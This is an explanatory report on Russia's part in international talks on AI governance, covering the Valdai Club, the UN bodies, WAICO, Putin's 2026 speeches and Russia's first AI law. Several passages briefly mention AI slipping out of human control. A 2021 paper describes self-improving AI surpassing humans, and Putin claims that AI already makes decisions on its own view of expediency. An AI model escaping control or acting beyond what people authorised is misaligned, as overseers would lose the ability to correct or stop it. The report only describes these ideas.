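# Russia, the Valdai Discussion Club and International Talks on AI Safety and Governance

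## What dialogue forums are and where governments discuss AI

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of these are national, but AI's effects cross borders and only a small number of states and companies can build it, so governments have begun to discuss it with one another. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) puts the number of governance initiatives worldwide at 2,220 in November 2025, and notes that 118 countries remain outside the existing international initiatives.

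Much of this discussion takes place in dialogue forums, which are recurring meetings where officials, experts or both discuss policy but cannot make binding decisions. The Russian example is the Valdai Discussion Club, which brings Russian and foreign experts together every year. China holds the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the United Kingdom began a series of AI summits in 2023. Governments also discuss AI in intergovernmental organisations and at treaty conferences, where states can take on legal obligations. Russia takes part in some of these venues but not others.

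### Three tracks

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. *Peace Terms* (2011), a glossary from the United States Institute of Peace, defines track 1 as formal discussion, typically between high-level political and military leaders, about treaties and other agreements. In track 2, academics, religious leaders and people from non-governmental organisations meet unofficially to build relationships and try out ideas that may later inform the formal talks. They can speak more freely than a minister. In track 1.5, officials take part but talk informally, as in track 2.

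The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in late September 2026 belongs to track 1. *Waico* (2026), an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times, treats it as a pragmatic attempt to set limits on an escalating technology war.

The clearest case of track 2 dialogue is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes the first two. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, attended the first with three Chinese colleagues and signed a joint statement on reducing the risks of advanced AI. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, ended with a joint list of red lines that developers should not cross. The participants were private experts, but the Chinese scientists were closer to government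 than the track 2 label suggests. Sheehan points out that Chinese academics tend to make up the state's advisory bodies and that officials consult them when developing policy.

Valdai comes closest to track 1.5. According to *Путин*, by the Russian television channel Пятый канал (2026), scholars, politicians and public figures attend its events, and the Russian president has met the participants of the annual meeting since the club began. The fit is loose because a president's address to a plenary session is a public performance, while the glossary describes track 1.5 as problem-solving among officials and non-officials.

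### What a forum can produce

The simplest thing a dialogue forum produces is a speech. At the Valdai meeting on 1 October 2026, President Vladimir Putin called for the world to work out rules for using AI in good time, according to the state news agency РИА Новости (*Миру нужно своевременно выработать правила использования ИИ, заявил Путин*, 2026). Such a speech is good evidence of the position a government wishes to present, but it commits nobody, including the speaker.

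Experts sometimes use forums to publish reports. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-affiliated research institute, released a report it had written with influential policy advisers. They argued that governments should treat the results of AI safety research, such as tools for assessing risk, as public goods, funding them with public money and sharing them widely.

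Declarations carry more political weight because governments sign them. The best known in this field is the Bletchley Declaration, issued in November 2023 at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-nine parties signed it, including China, the United States and the European Union, but it placed no new requirements on them. Sheehan adds that China had reasons to sign whether or not its leaders shared the fears in the text, since Chinese officials worry about being excluded from international rule-making. For any government, signing a declaration is therefore weak evidence of agreement about the danger.

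The most consequential product of these forums is a draft that diplomats later use. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General announced an advisory body of 39 experts. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 with seven recommendations, the first two being an independent scientific panel and an intergovernmental dialogue on AI governance. Member states included both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted the same month. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the two bodies by resolution 79/325. Arevik Martirosyan, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry, thinks the expert format may have been intended to advance the main recommendations quickly, before governments could begin to argue over them.

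Camelli and de Mooij, at New York University, describe the same sequence without the suspicion, so the two accounts agree at least on the facts. This advisory body differed from an ordinary forum because the Secretary-General had convened it to receive proposals. A conference of scholars has no such route into the General Assembly.

### Safety, security and the most capable systems

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, including harm from accidents, misuse and loss of control. Some writers use the term only for catastrophic risks. The broader sense is more useful for comparing governments, because several of them worry mainly about other harms.

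Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. The Bletchley summit concentrated on frontier models.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, and his colleagues described one way it might happen in a 2021 paper. In their account, a system with general abilities improves its own design, each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and it comes to far surpass human abilities. They thought the result would be catastrophic unless people had prepared countermeasures. Scientists disagree about how likely loss of control is and when it could happen, and some people in AI policy regard the subject as a distraction from harms that AI already causes, such as biased sentencing algorithms.

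Language complicates all comparisons between these governments. English distinguishes safety, which mostly concerns accidents and faults, from security, which concerns people who mean harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, defines nuclear safety by the prevention of accidents and nuclear security by the response to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. The Russian word *bezopasnost* covers both meanings, as does the Chinese word *anquan*. The online dictionary Multitran places the agency's two definitions under a single Russian phrase. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) interpreted the new name as a sign of changing views about risk and a possibly dangerous narrowing of focus. Chinese and Russian translations of the institute's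 name could use the same noun before and after the change.

This can make two governments look closer than they are. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw in it a surprising consensus between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) compares the pledge with a group of Chinese standards from March 2025 that also use the word *anquan*. Ten of the same companies contributed to these standards, which require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions and guard against 31 risks. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", including harm to national unity and social stability.

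Chinese officials may not always mean censorship when they write *anquan*. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan* in a passage on threats to the public, alongside food and drug safety and biosecurity. Sheehan concludes that the leadership had large-scale hazards in mind there, because the same document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. To tell what the word means in a given text, a reader has to look at which harms the text lists under it.

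The same problem appears in the agreement that Russia and twenty-eight other states signed in Shanghai in July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives WAICO's aim as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The agency's Russian report, Синьхуа's *29 стран подписали соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества* (2026), uses a form of *bezopasnyy* for "safe", which a Russian official could just as well read as "secure".

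### The main venues

The table lists the places where governments discuss AI and where the later disagreements arise. BRICS is a group of large non-Western economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. REAIM refers to the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

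| Venue | Founder | Year | Who takes part | Do its texts bind? | Does Russia take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valdai Discussion Club | RIA Novosti, a foreign-policy council and two journals | 2004 | Russian and foreign experts, Russian officials | No | Yes, as host |
| World AI Conference | Chinese state bodies | 2018 | Officials, companies, scientists | No | A minister was in Shanghai on its eve in 2026 |
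| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China | 2009 (first summit) | Member governments | No | Yes, founding member |
| WAICO | 29 states, on China's proposal | 2026 | Member governments | The founding agreement does, for states that accept it | Yes, founding signatory |
| AI summits | United Kingdom | 2023 | Governments, companies, researchers | No | Not at Bletchley |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | UN General Assembly | 2025 | All member states and other groups; 40 experts on the Panel | No | Yes, in the Global Dialogue |
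| CCW | States, at a UN conference | 1980 | States that have joined | Yes, for states that accept them | Yes |
| REAIM | Netherlands and South Korea | 2023 | Governments, companies, researchers | No | Not in 2023 |

The Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ names Valdai's founders in *Миру еще предстоит учиться жить с искусственным интеллектом, заявил Путин* (2026).

Only two rows contain binding texts, and neither venue has a general power to regulate AI. The CCW deals with particular kinds of weapons. The WAICO agreement, which *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes as a treaty, creates an organisation. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (Интерфакс, 2026) lists the organisation's main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source software. These forms of cooperation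 do not limit what a state may build. Signing was only a first step for Russia, whose government formally accepted the agreement in November 2026, according to the state broadcaster's report *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Вести.ru, 2026). By then, the number of signatories had grown to 38, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (Клерк.ру, 2026).

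The two UN bodies have no power to legislate either. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for two days a year, governments, companies, scientists and civil society groups exchange views but do not negotiate a text. The forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity and write annual reports on risks and opportunities, which are meant to inform policy but not prescribe it. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. Martirosyan says military AI was left out to keep disputes about weapons from blocking the civilian talks. It is therefore discussed in separate venues.

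Russia was absent from the first meetings of both summit series that American allies began in 2023, but it takes part in forums that any state can join and in groups that it or China helped to found. Likewise, no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the 29 original signatories of WAICO.

Four positions recur across these venues:

- Russia wants states to set the rules and to keep control of the technology at home. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, in the statement that Интерфакс carried, called for transparent rules for technologies that operate across borders.
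- China and its partners put cooperation and access to technology first, especially for poorer countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whom the Italian newspaper quotes in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026), spoke of a fair and reasonable system of global governance.
- European and allied governments combine summit declarations with law of their own. The European Union, for example, has introduced binding testing requirements for high-risk and general-purpose systems.
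- The United States since 2025 has relied on executive orders, voluntary disclosure by companies and non-binding guidance, and it opposes global rules.

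## What the Valdai Discussion Club and other Russian institutes say about AI

The Valdai Discussion Club dates from September 2004 and is named after Lake Valdai, near Veliky Novgorod, where it held its first conference. Its founders were РИА Новости, the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy (a non-governmental association of foreign-policy specialists) and two journals, Russia in Global Affairs and Russia Profile. Вести.ru also lists The Moscow Times, an English-language newspaper, as a founder, but ПРАЙМ does not.

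For its first ten years the club mainly explained Russia to foreigners. Even the tenth-anniversary meeting had Russia's own diversity as its theme, according to *Jubilee With Everything But the Unexpected*, written for the Carnegie Endowment (Malashenko, 2013). This changed in 2014, some months after Russia annexed Crimea and its relations with Western governments broke down. Putin told that year's meeting that the club had new co-organisers, including non-governmental organisations, expert groups and leading universities (*Putin's speech at the Valdai Club 2014*, 2014). He also mentioned an idea to widen the discussions from Russia to global politics and the economy, and hoped the changes would strengthen the club's influence. Пятый канал describes the result as a move from "telling the world about Russia" to shaping the global agenda.

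Without that change AI would hardly have a place on the programme, since developers build the leading models outside Russia. The older purpose still survives. When Putin closed the 2026 plenary, he thanked the audience because most of them were experts with an interest in Russia, according to 72news.ru's *Путин поблагодарил участников клуба «Валдай» за интерес к России* (2026). He also hoped that people in other countries, including those that influence events, could hear what the club discussed.

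### How the club works

The World Economic Forum's short profile *Fyodor Lukyanov* lists Lukyanov as research director, since 2015, of the foundation that develops and supports the club. He has also edited Russia in Global Affairs since 2002 and became chairman of the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy in 2012, so he holds leading posts in the club and in two of the bodies that founded it. He also moderates the president's plenary session. Timofei Bordachev, the club's programme director, works at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university where Lukyanov is a research professor. The club's view of world politics therefore comes from a fairly small circle of Moscow specialists.

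The state has been involved from the beginning through РИА Новости, a state agency, though that does not establish who pays for the meetings today. РИА Новости and ПРАЙМ both belong to the state media company Rossiya Segodnya, which affects how one should read the press coverage. This matters little for Putin's words, because privately owned newspapers printed the same quotations. More caution is due with ПРАЙМ's description of Valdai, attached to its news reports, as one of the world's leading platforms for contact between Russian and international elites.

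Each annual meeting starts from a report, which according to Rossiiskaya gazeta (2025), the Russian government's newspaper, offers a hypothesis about what Russian experts see as most important in world affairs that year. Statesmen, political scientists, technology specialists and people from the arts then discuss it for four days, and the meeting ends with the president's plenary session. Foreign guests can dispute the hypothesis, but the Russian hosts have chosen the question under discussion.

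The meeting's participants come from many countries, including some that are not friendly to Russia. According to Russia in Global Affairs' *Fyodor Lukyanov Moderated the Plenary Session of the 22nd Annual Meeting*, the 2025 meeting in Sochi had 140 participants from 42 countries. Most of the countries the journal names are outside the West, including China, India, Iran and Brazil, but it also lists Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants attend as individuals, and people who accept an invitation to hear the Russian president are unlikely to represent the range of opinion in their home countries. An American scholar's presence is therefore no sign of the US government's views, and agreement among participants is weak evidence of agreement between countries.

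### AI on the club's agenda before 2026

At the November 2024 meeting, Putin called for sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, data and computing a state controls itself, so that no foreign power can switch it off or shape its answers. He has since developed the idea at AI Journey, a Russian technology conference. Putin treated AI as a question of national independence, and the club's experts have often done the same. On 13 February 2025 they discussed the AI race between the United States and China, in which Russia is a bystander with a strong interest in the outcome. Another club discussion dealt with the ethics of AI.

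By autumn 2025, the development of AI was a listed subject at the Valdai Club's annual meeting, along with the use of force, the fate of democracy, migration and what Russia in Global Affairs calls "scientific and technological sovereignty". The World AI Conference in Shanghai, by contrast, is devoted entirely to AI.

The longest treatment is *Rewiring: Artificial Intelligence and Power in Global Politics*, a report by young Russian and Chinese authors. Judging by its title, it concerns power between states more than the technical work on AI safety that scientists discuss at the International Dialogues. The Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy institute in Moscow, lists Bordachev first among the authors on its website. At least one of the others graduated from Valdai's programme for young researchers. Anna Sytnik, a political scientist at the HSE centre where Bordachev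 is academic supervisor, led the team and wrote the introduction, the fifth chapter and the recommendations. Maria Bazlutskaya, executive director of the Coordination Laboratory, a Russian non-profit that Sytnik manages, wrote the first chapter.

Nan Hao, who held a 2025–2026 fellowship from the Ploughshares Fund and Horizon 2045, wrote the second chapter. The Ploughshares Fund is an American foundation that works to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. Nan Hao's contribution to a report by Valdai's programme director shows that Russian, Chinese and American arms-control circles still have some professional contact despite poor official relations.

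### The plenary of 1 October 2026

The twenty-third annual meeting took place in the Moscow region from 28 September to 1 October 2026, according to Sputnik's *Putin Adresses Valdai International Discussion Club Plenary Session* (2026). Its theme was responsibility for the future, and its subtitle was a question about whether the possible has limits. Putin spoke on the last evening, at the National Centre "Russia" in Moscow.

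Lukyanov opened by summarising the previous three days. According to Комсомольская правда's transcript, *Полная стенограмма речи Владимира Путина на форуме «Валдай» 1 октября 2026 года* (2026), he picked out change, responsibility and calm as the main ideas, and added that calm had caused rather intense argument. The year's report was titled "No Panic". Lukyanov attributed no view to any particular guest and did not mention AI by name in his summary. Putin answered that the moderator might want everyone to be calm, but the acute problems had not gone away. He said the most urgent was how to preserve peace when states had thrown out many old legal norms and new ones had not yet appeared.

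In the speech, Putin mentioned AI as one of many changes, along with climate, medicine, energy and demography. Комсомольская правда's *Выступление и речь Владимира Путина на форуме Валдай 1 октября 2026 года* (2026), a digest of the speech, lists three ways he then said technology could lead to general destruction: military conflict, rapid damage to the environment, and the loss of control over technological processes that people have started. The last is the closest he came to what AI researchers mean by loss of control, but it is broader than their term, since it would also cover an engineered virus.

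#### Digital totalitarianism

Headlines focused on Putin's statement that the rapid development of AI would affect humanity's intellectual level and its spiritual and cultural heritage. He said specialists now study these social effects even more closely than the technical and economic ones. He approved of "careful digitalisation", which Channel Five (Пятый канал) explains as refusing to let such technologies spread unchecked into areas that matter for people's moral development.

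He added that experts were increasingly alarmed that AI could become another attempt to make everyone the same, this time through algorithms that "someone" had tuned. He called this digital totalitarianism and said it would be a gloomy, inhumane dead end, like the totalitarian societies of the past. The fear has some basis, because a few models now answer questions for very large numbers of people, and whoever trains a model can influence what its answers present as normal or true.

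Putin did not identify the "someone". His speech criticised Western hegemony, so many listeners will have thought of American companies, and another passage supports that reading. In it, he asked how states that increasingly depend on digital systems could secure their sovereignty. Rossiiskaya gazeta quotes him as wanting them to protect their security and distinct identity without cutting themselves off from world progress or falling behind in technology. On this view, the danger comes from outside the country, and the state protects its people from it.

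The business newspaper Коммерсантъ understood the phrase differently. Its report of the same evening links digital totalitarianism to social scoring, mass surveillance, and the use of AI for decisions that affect people's rights, all of which governments do to their own citizens. The remedies it recalls from earlier debates also protect individuals against institutions. They include requiring organisations to prove that an algorithm is safe, giving people a right to have its decisions reviewed, and banning discriminatory criteria by law.

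A state that runs its own models on its own computers has answered the worry about foreign influence, but it has also gained the means to do what Коммерсантъ describes. Sovereign AI therefore addresses only half of the danger that Putin named. To address the other half, citizens need rights they can enforce against their own government, and the sovereignty passage includes none.

#### Systems that decide for themselves

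Putin also said that in some cases AI had already made decisions based on its own idea of what was expedient. He said this applied to both civilian and military uses, and that algorithms would take on more and more responsibility. Rossiiskaya gazeta prints the remark without an example, so it is hard to tell what he had in mind. He could have meant a weapon that selects its own target, or a program that takes an unexpected route to an ordinary goal. These are separate problems, because commanders chose to let the weapon select targets and can reverse that choice, while nobody intended the program's behaviour.

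Putin did not conclude that anyone should slow AI down. According to Коммерсантъ's summary of the speech, he said that progress, including AI, cannot be stopped and that its role will grow. The news agency Regnum quotes him as saying the same evening that a great state must keep up with the times and ideally run ahead of them. He also thought that humanity could turn the technological revolution from a set of threats into a range of opportunities. At an earlier meeting with students and young researchers in Novosibirsk, he had said that technological change did not frighten him. He therefore combines warnings about AI with a policy of adopting it quickly.

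РИА Новости reported Putin's call for timely rules on the use of AI at 20:44, and ПРАЙМ reported his remark that AI should be a tool in human hands at 21:13. ПРАЙМ had reported the words on digital totalitarianism about two hours earlier, at 18:57, which suggests that Putin made the two later remarks in the discussion after his prepared speech. They may be less considered than the rest, and it would be unwise to treat them as the outline of a proposal.

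РИА Новости's news flash reported Putin's call for rules in a single line, with no forum, date or list of things to forbid. The rest of the speech shows why supplying these details would be difficult. Putin said that where common rules are missing, individual countries try to impose their own, which is a reason to want an agreement. But he also complained that the West has disproportionate influence in the United Nations, the obvious place to negotiate one, and Ведомости reports that he thought consensus on UN reform would be hard to reach.

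The headline omits a qualification in Putin's remark about a tool. He said that AI can and should be a tool in human hands "at any rate, as of today", and that final decisions must of course rest with a person. He may simply have been careful about the future, but the qualification fits awkwardly with his statement that AI already makes some decisions by itself, because a rule that people must decide is most needed once machines can. A commitment qualified by "as of today" would not reassure another government much.

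### The Petrov incident

Putin illustrated the military danger of AI with a story from September 1983. An officer named Petrov was on duty when the Soviet warning system registered the launch of five American ballistic missiles, and he correctly suspected a fault. Putin said everything could have turned out differently if artificial intelligence had been in Petrov's place, the broadcaster RTVI reported. He added that digital and automated warfare leads to dehumanisation and savagery.

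The incident is well documented. Stanislav Petrov was a lieutenant colonel at an early-warning centre outside Moscow, and the alarm came from satellites that watched American missile fields. He reported it to his superiors as false. In later interviews he said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had shown nothing to confirm the launch. He also admitted that he had not been certain. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the alarm, because the satellites registered it as the flames of rocket engines.

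The story is good evidence that an automatic system can be wrong while it reports high confidence. A person may notice the error by using knowledge the system does not take into account, such as Petrov's general idea of how a nuclear war would begin. It is also a fairly candid example for a Russian president to choose, since the faulty satellite system was Soviet.

The Petrov case is much weaker as evidence about AI. The 1983 system was a set of sensors with a program to interpret them, and nobody has tested a modern model in Petrov's role. The outcome would depend on what the designers had given the model to work with. A model that had learned to rely on the satellites would have passed the alarm on, but one that also had the radar data and some information about what a first strike looks like could have reached Petrov's conclusion for the same reasons.

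Petrov also had no power to launch anything. His task was to judge the warning and report it to other people, who would have been involved before any decision to retaliate. If a machine had replaced only him, those people would still have been in place, though with a worse report and a few minutes to consider it. The case therefore supports human judgement at the warning stage. States have begun separate negotiations on the further question of whether to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

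It is also risky to generalise from Petrov alone, since the world remembers him because he was right to doubt the alarm. Another officer on the same shift might have followed the instructions and confirmed the attack, so having a human present was not enough by itself. Petrov's readiness to distrust his equipment helped, as did an organisation that let him report his doubt. A rule that a person must approve every decision guarantees neither, particularly if the person has seconds to respond and is used to the machine being correct.

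In the same speech Putin said it was time to raise the question of the laws of war again. He claimed that Russian forces had always observed them and had never been the first to attack civilian infrastructure. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт treats this claim as disputed, pointing out that Russian strikes on civilian sites in Ukraine are the subject of international investigations and accusations. States considering new rules for military AI will judge Russia's interest in them partly by its record on the laws of war.

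### Other Russian institutes

Putin's remarks at Valdai are broad and mostly about politics. Russian AI policy specialists deal with narrower questions, often alongside officials and companies.

The clearest example is the AI Centre at MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university in Moscow. Its director, Anna Abramova, sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, whose main proposals the General Assembly later adopted. Few Russians have been as closely involved in shaping an international agreement on AI. She has also worked with the World Internet Conference, a forum that China hosts.

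Abramova's part in the advisory body shows that approaches differ within Russia. Putin told the Valdai audience that the United Nations is run far less collegially and democratically than its founders intended. Martirosyan was suspicious of the advisory body's expert format, while Abramova took part in it and helped to shape the result. All three positions can serve the same national interest, since a country may criticise an institution and still want its own expert to take part. But they lead to different behaviour, and only participation lets Russia help write the first draft.

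At home the MGIMO centre has a more practical agenda than the president's. In September 2026 Abramova spoke at the anniversary forum of the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), which links the communications authorities of post-Soviet states. Her session was on the potential and risks of AI, and its title also mentioned infrastructure and regulation. RCC (2026) lists the other speakers as Alexander Shoytov, a deputy minister of digital development, and managers from the technology group T1 and the telecommunications company Rostelecom. The session was more strictly track 1.5 than Valdai's plenary, because an official sat on a panel with the people who would have to build the systems and follow the rules.

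A year earlier, Anna Abramova of the MGIMO AI Centre had been due to join a panel called "AI Without Borders", on collaboration as a driver of success. *Anna Abramova to Speak at the II International Symposium “Creating the Future”* lists a producer from TV BRICS, an international media network, as the moderator. The other speakers include Arutyun Avetisyan, who directs a programming institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The venue was the National Centre "Russia", where Putin asked a year later how states could protect their digital sovereignty. Russia can pursue both collaboration and digital sovereignty if it works mainly with countries it trusts, and having a moderator from a BRICS broadcaster fits that pattern. The two aims conflict where the most useful partner is also the one Moscow fears, as with advanced chips and models from the United States.

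The Russian International Affairs Council's interests are closer to Valdai's. The Russian state set it up in 2010 to connect diplomacy with research. The council publicised *Rewiring*, whose authors come from the same group that the club draws on, so agreement between the two institutes should not count as independent confirmation.

The PIR Center, a Moscow non-governmental institute founded in the 1990s that specialises in nuclear non-proliferation, approaches AI from a background in arms control. Arms control specialists are used to asking exactly what a treaty would prohibit and how each side could verify the other's compliance. Putin did not answer either question when he called for timely rules.

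## Russia's official position: national control and rules agreed between states

Putin called only briefly at Valdai for timely rules on AI, but his government set out a fuller position in speeches, a law and a diplomatic statement between late 2025 and late 2026. Most of it concerns Russia itself. Officials argue that a country that relies on foreign AI is not fully independent. In their view, a country should therefore build its own models and decide for itself when they are safe, and international rules should leave it free to do so.

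### The argument from sovereignty

Russia's official position starts from the premise that the country cannot allow itself to depend on foreign neural networks, the software behind modern AI, as Putin said according to Sputnik's *Russia Cannot be Dependent on Foreign AI Networks, It's Matter of Sovereignty* (2025). He was speaking on 19 November 2025 at AI Journey, the annual conference of Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that is also one of Russia's main AI developers.

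At the same conference a year later he gave two reasons. The better-supported one is that a foreign supplier can cut a country off. The state news agency TASS quotes him as warning against a situation Russia had already experienced, in which someone presses a button and everything stops working. Regnum connects this with the foreign companies that left the Russian market, and their departure did expose firms that relied on foreign software. Governments can also restrict access to AI models. According to the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow centre for economic research, the US Commerce Department used export controls to limit access to two advanced models from the American company Anthropic (*Новые законы в России*, 2026). Still, most of the foreign companies left because Russia had invaded Ukraine, and a state on good terms with its suppliers runs a smaller risk.

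The other reason, according to Putin, is that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests them to millions of users and so shapes how they think. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had made a similar point some years earlier. The regional news agency Tatar-inform reported him as saying that Sberbank's GigaChat and the American ChatGPT had different pictures of the world and different ideas of good and bad. Asking two models the same questions can show whether their answers differ, but it is much harder to show that those answers change what a population believes.

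Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that Putin concluded Russia must itself set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other software. His reasons don't support a conclusion this strong. A country can run its own models and train them on its own values while still accepting a common test of, say, whether a model helps people attack power grids. Russia already does something similar with nuclear energy. It builds its own reactors but belongs to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose members report on their plants and review each other's reports.

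In that passage Putin was speaking only about Russia, but in December 2025 the Foreign Ministry's board met to discuss how to promote Russian approaches to AI abroad. Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025) reports that the board set the direction for defending these approaches in negotiations and paid special attention to the UN's new Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel. The board reaffirmed that Russia should work with foreign partners against digital inequality, and that the UN Charter should guide their cooperation on the security of states. It also stressed the demand in developing countries for Russian experience and AI products.

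The reference to the Charter matters most for international rules. The Charter affirms the sovereign equality of all members and bars the United Nations from intervening in essentially domestic matters. Rules on this basis would come from governments, each with an equal say, and would respect national law. But the ministry's public account of the meeting contains no draft rule and no minimum standard for every state. An agreement could fully respect the Charter without requiring anything of AI developers.

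Russian officials also argue that restrictions on technology make countries less equal. The board mentioned digital inequality without blaming anyone. The economy ministry is more direct about Russia's own case in slides from 2026, where it complains that Russia has no chips of its own, that deliveries are difficult, and that most top-ranked scientific conferences limit access for Russian researchers. The slides end with the aim that Russia stop being an observer and deal with others as an equal.

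The complaint has some merit, since export controls on chips widen the gap between countries that have the computing power for AI and those that don't. However, Russia would itself gain from wider access, because it is under sanctions and hopes to sell AI to developing countries. Poorer states can support wider access without sharing Russia's reasons.

### From "ruler of the world" to mass adoption

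In September 2017 Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that whoever became the leader in AI would be the ruler of the world. He added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge, as it does with nuclear technology. Foreign commentators have often quoted the first remark as evidence that Russia sees AI as a race for dominance, but they quote the rest less often.

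He revised the remark at AI Journey on 26 November 2026. According to TASS's summary, he said people used to think that the leading nation would become "ruler of the world", but today even the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority. In his view, a country now gets ahead by reorganising its management, industry and social services so that people and autonomous systems work well together. He added that AI was becoming a public good that nobody could monopolise, which he had presented only as a hope in 2017.

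The revision suits Russia's position. The economy ministry's slides divide the world into leaders, consumers, and countries that have their own AI and are trying to catch up. They list only the United States and China as leaders, and put Russia in the catching-up group with India, Japan, South Korea and the EU countries. A government in that group has an obvious reason to say that owning the best model matters less than using AI well. That claim may also be right, because a model does nothing for an economy until firms and public offices use it. But Putin has not given up on leading, and he introduced his proposal for a new strategy as a way to occupy "leading positions".

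#### The strategy to 2036

Putin proposed updating the national AI strategy and adding a national action plan. According to Kommersant (Коммерсантъ), the existing strategy ends in 2030, and TASS reports that Putin proposed extending it, though several reports describe it as already running to 2036. Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* reports that a presidential commission will prepare both documents.

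Much of the speech was about money and electricity. Putin wanted more data centres, a modernised power grid and new nuclear plants, large and small, with private investors sharing the cost. He warned that AI projects might not pay off and that banks lending to them should take this into account. He still wanted to move quickly, because Russia is short of workers and he thinks AI can make up for some of them.

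He was especially keen for developers to train domestic models on Russian data. Scientific and cultural institutions are to digitise archives and other reliable material for them to use. He called this a question of "the sovereignty of our thinking and our values".

#### Limits on AI agents

Putin was most specific about safety when he discussed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. According to Vedomosti, he said that foundation models only answered questions a couple of years ago but now serve as the "brain" of agents that plan work, contact other devices and correct their own mistakes. He also said that AI models already enter into contracts and make payments, Kommersant reports. He wants rules that limit their authority by listing the actions they may not perform without human involvement.

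Russia had expressed this idea earlier, in a statement submitted to a UN commission. In it, the head of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology said that human oversight must remain as "virtual employees" become more autonomous (Russian Federation, 2025).

This is more useful than Putin's general remark at Valdai eight weeks earlier that final decisions must rest with a person, because companies can follow a list of forbidden actions and an inspector can check whether they do. The list does not exist yet, and whoever writes it will have to define what a person's participation means, since an employee who approves several hundred payments an hour takes part in each only in a formal sense.

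Putin proposed liability insurance for mistakes by AI, covering both the developer and the service that uses the system. Digital platforms, banks, business associations and the AI Alliance, an association of Russian developers, are to agree on rules and propose them to the government. Insurance works well for frequent errors with a measurable financial cost, such as mistaken payments, because insurers can estimate the losses and charge careless firms more. It does little about a rare disaster whose losses would exceed any insurer's funds. The companies that would pay the premiums would also write the first draft of the rules.

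Putin attributed the risks mainly to how people use AI. He said it can multiply their mistakes and malicious intent, and can also cause harm in the military sphere. According to RIA Novosti, specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a sharp rise in cyberattacks that used AI. Putin ordered protection for the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses, but he rejected excessive prohibitions and said blocking technology was impossible.

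### The strategy, the ethics code and the law

Putin approved Russia's first national AI strategy in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024. One of its targets is for organisations to spend 850 billion roubles a year on AI by 2030. The Gaidar Institute puts this spending at 123 billion in 2022 and 281.4 billion in 2025, and calculates that it will reach about 1.12 trillion in 2030 if it keeps growing at the same rate. The target may therefore be too low, which gives the commission a practical reason to revise it.

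Sberbank, the internet company Yandex and other members of the AI Alliance signed the ethics code in Moscow in October 2021. Signatories promise to put human interests first and to keep people responsible for what AI systems do. The code covers only civilian uses. It is voluntary and has no legal penalties, so a company that ignores it mainly risks its reputation.

Russia had no law devoted to AI until 2026. The digital ministry published a strict draft in March. It would have required developers to create sovereign and national models entirely in Russia from Russian data, according to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026), and the state would have kept a register of trusted models. The draft also covered labelling of AI content and liability for deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound). The president's council on civil legislation criticised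 the original text, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By June officials had dropped compulsory labelling and put off the question of liability, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

The lower house of parliament, the State Duma, then passed the revised bill through all three readings in two days, according to the technology news site CNews. Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. Its general provisions came into force on 1 September 2026, and most of the duties follow on 1 March 2027, according to *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) in the law firm publication sl.legal.

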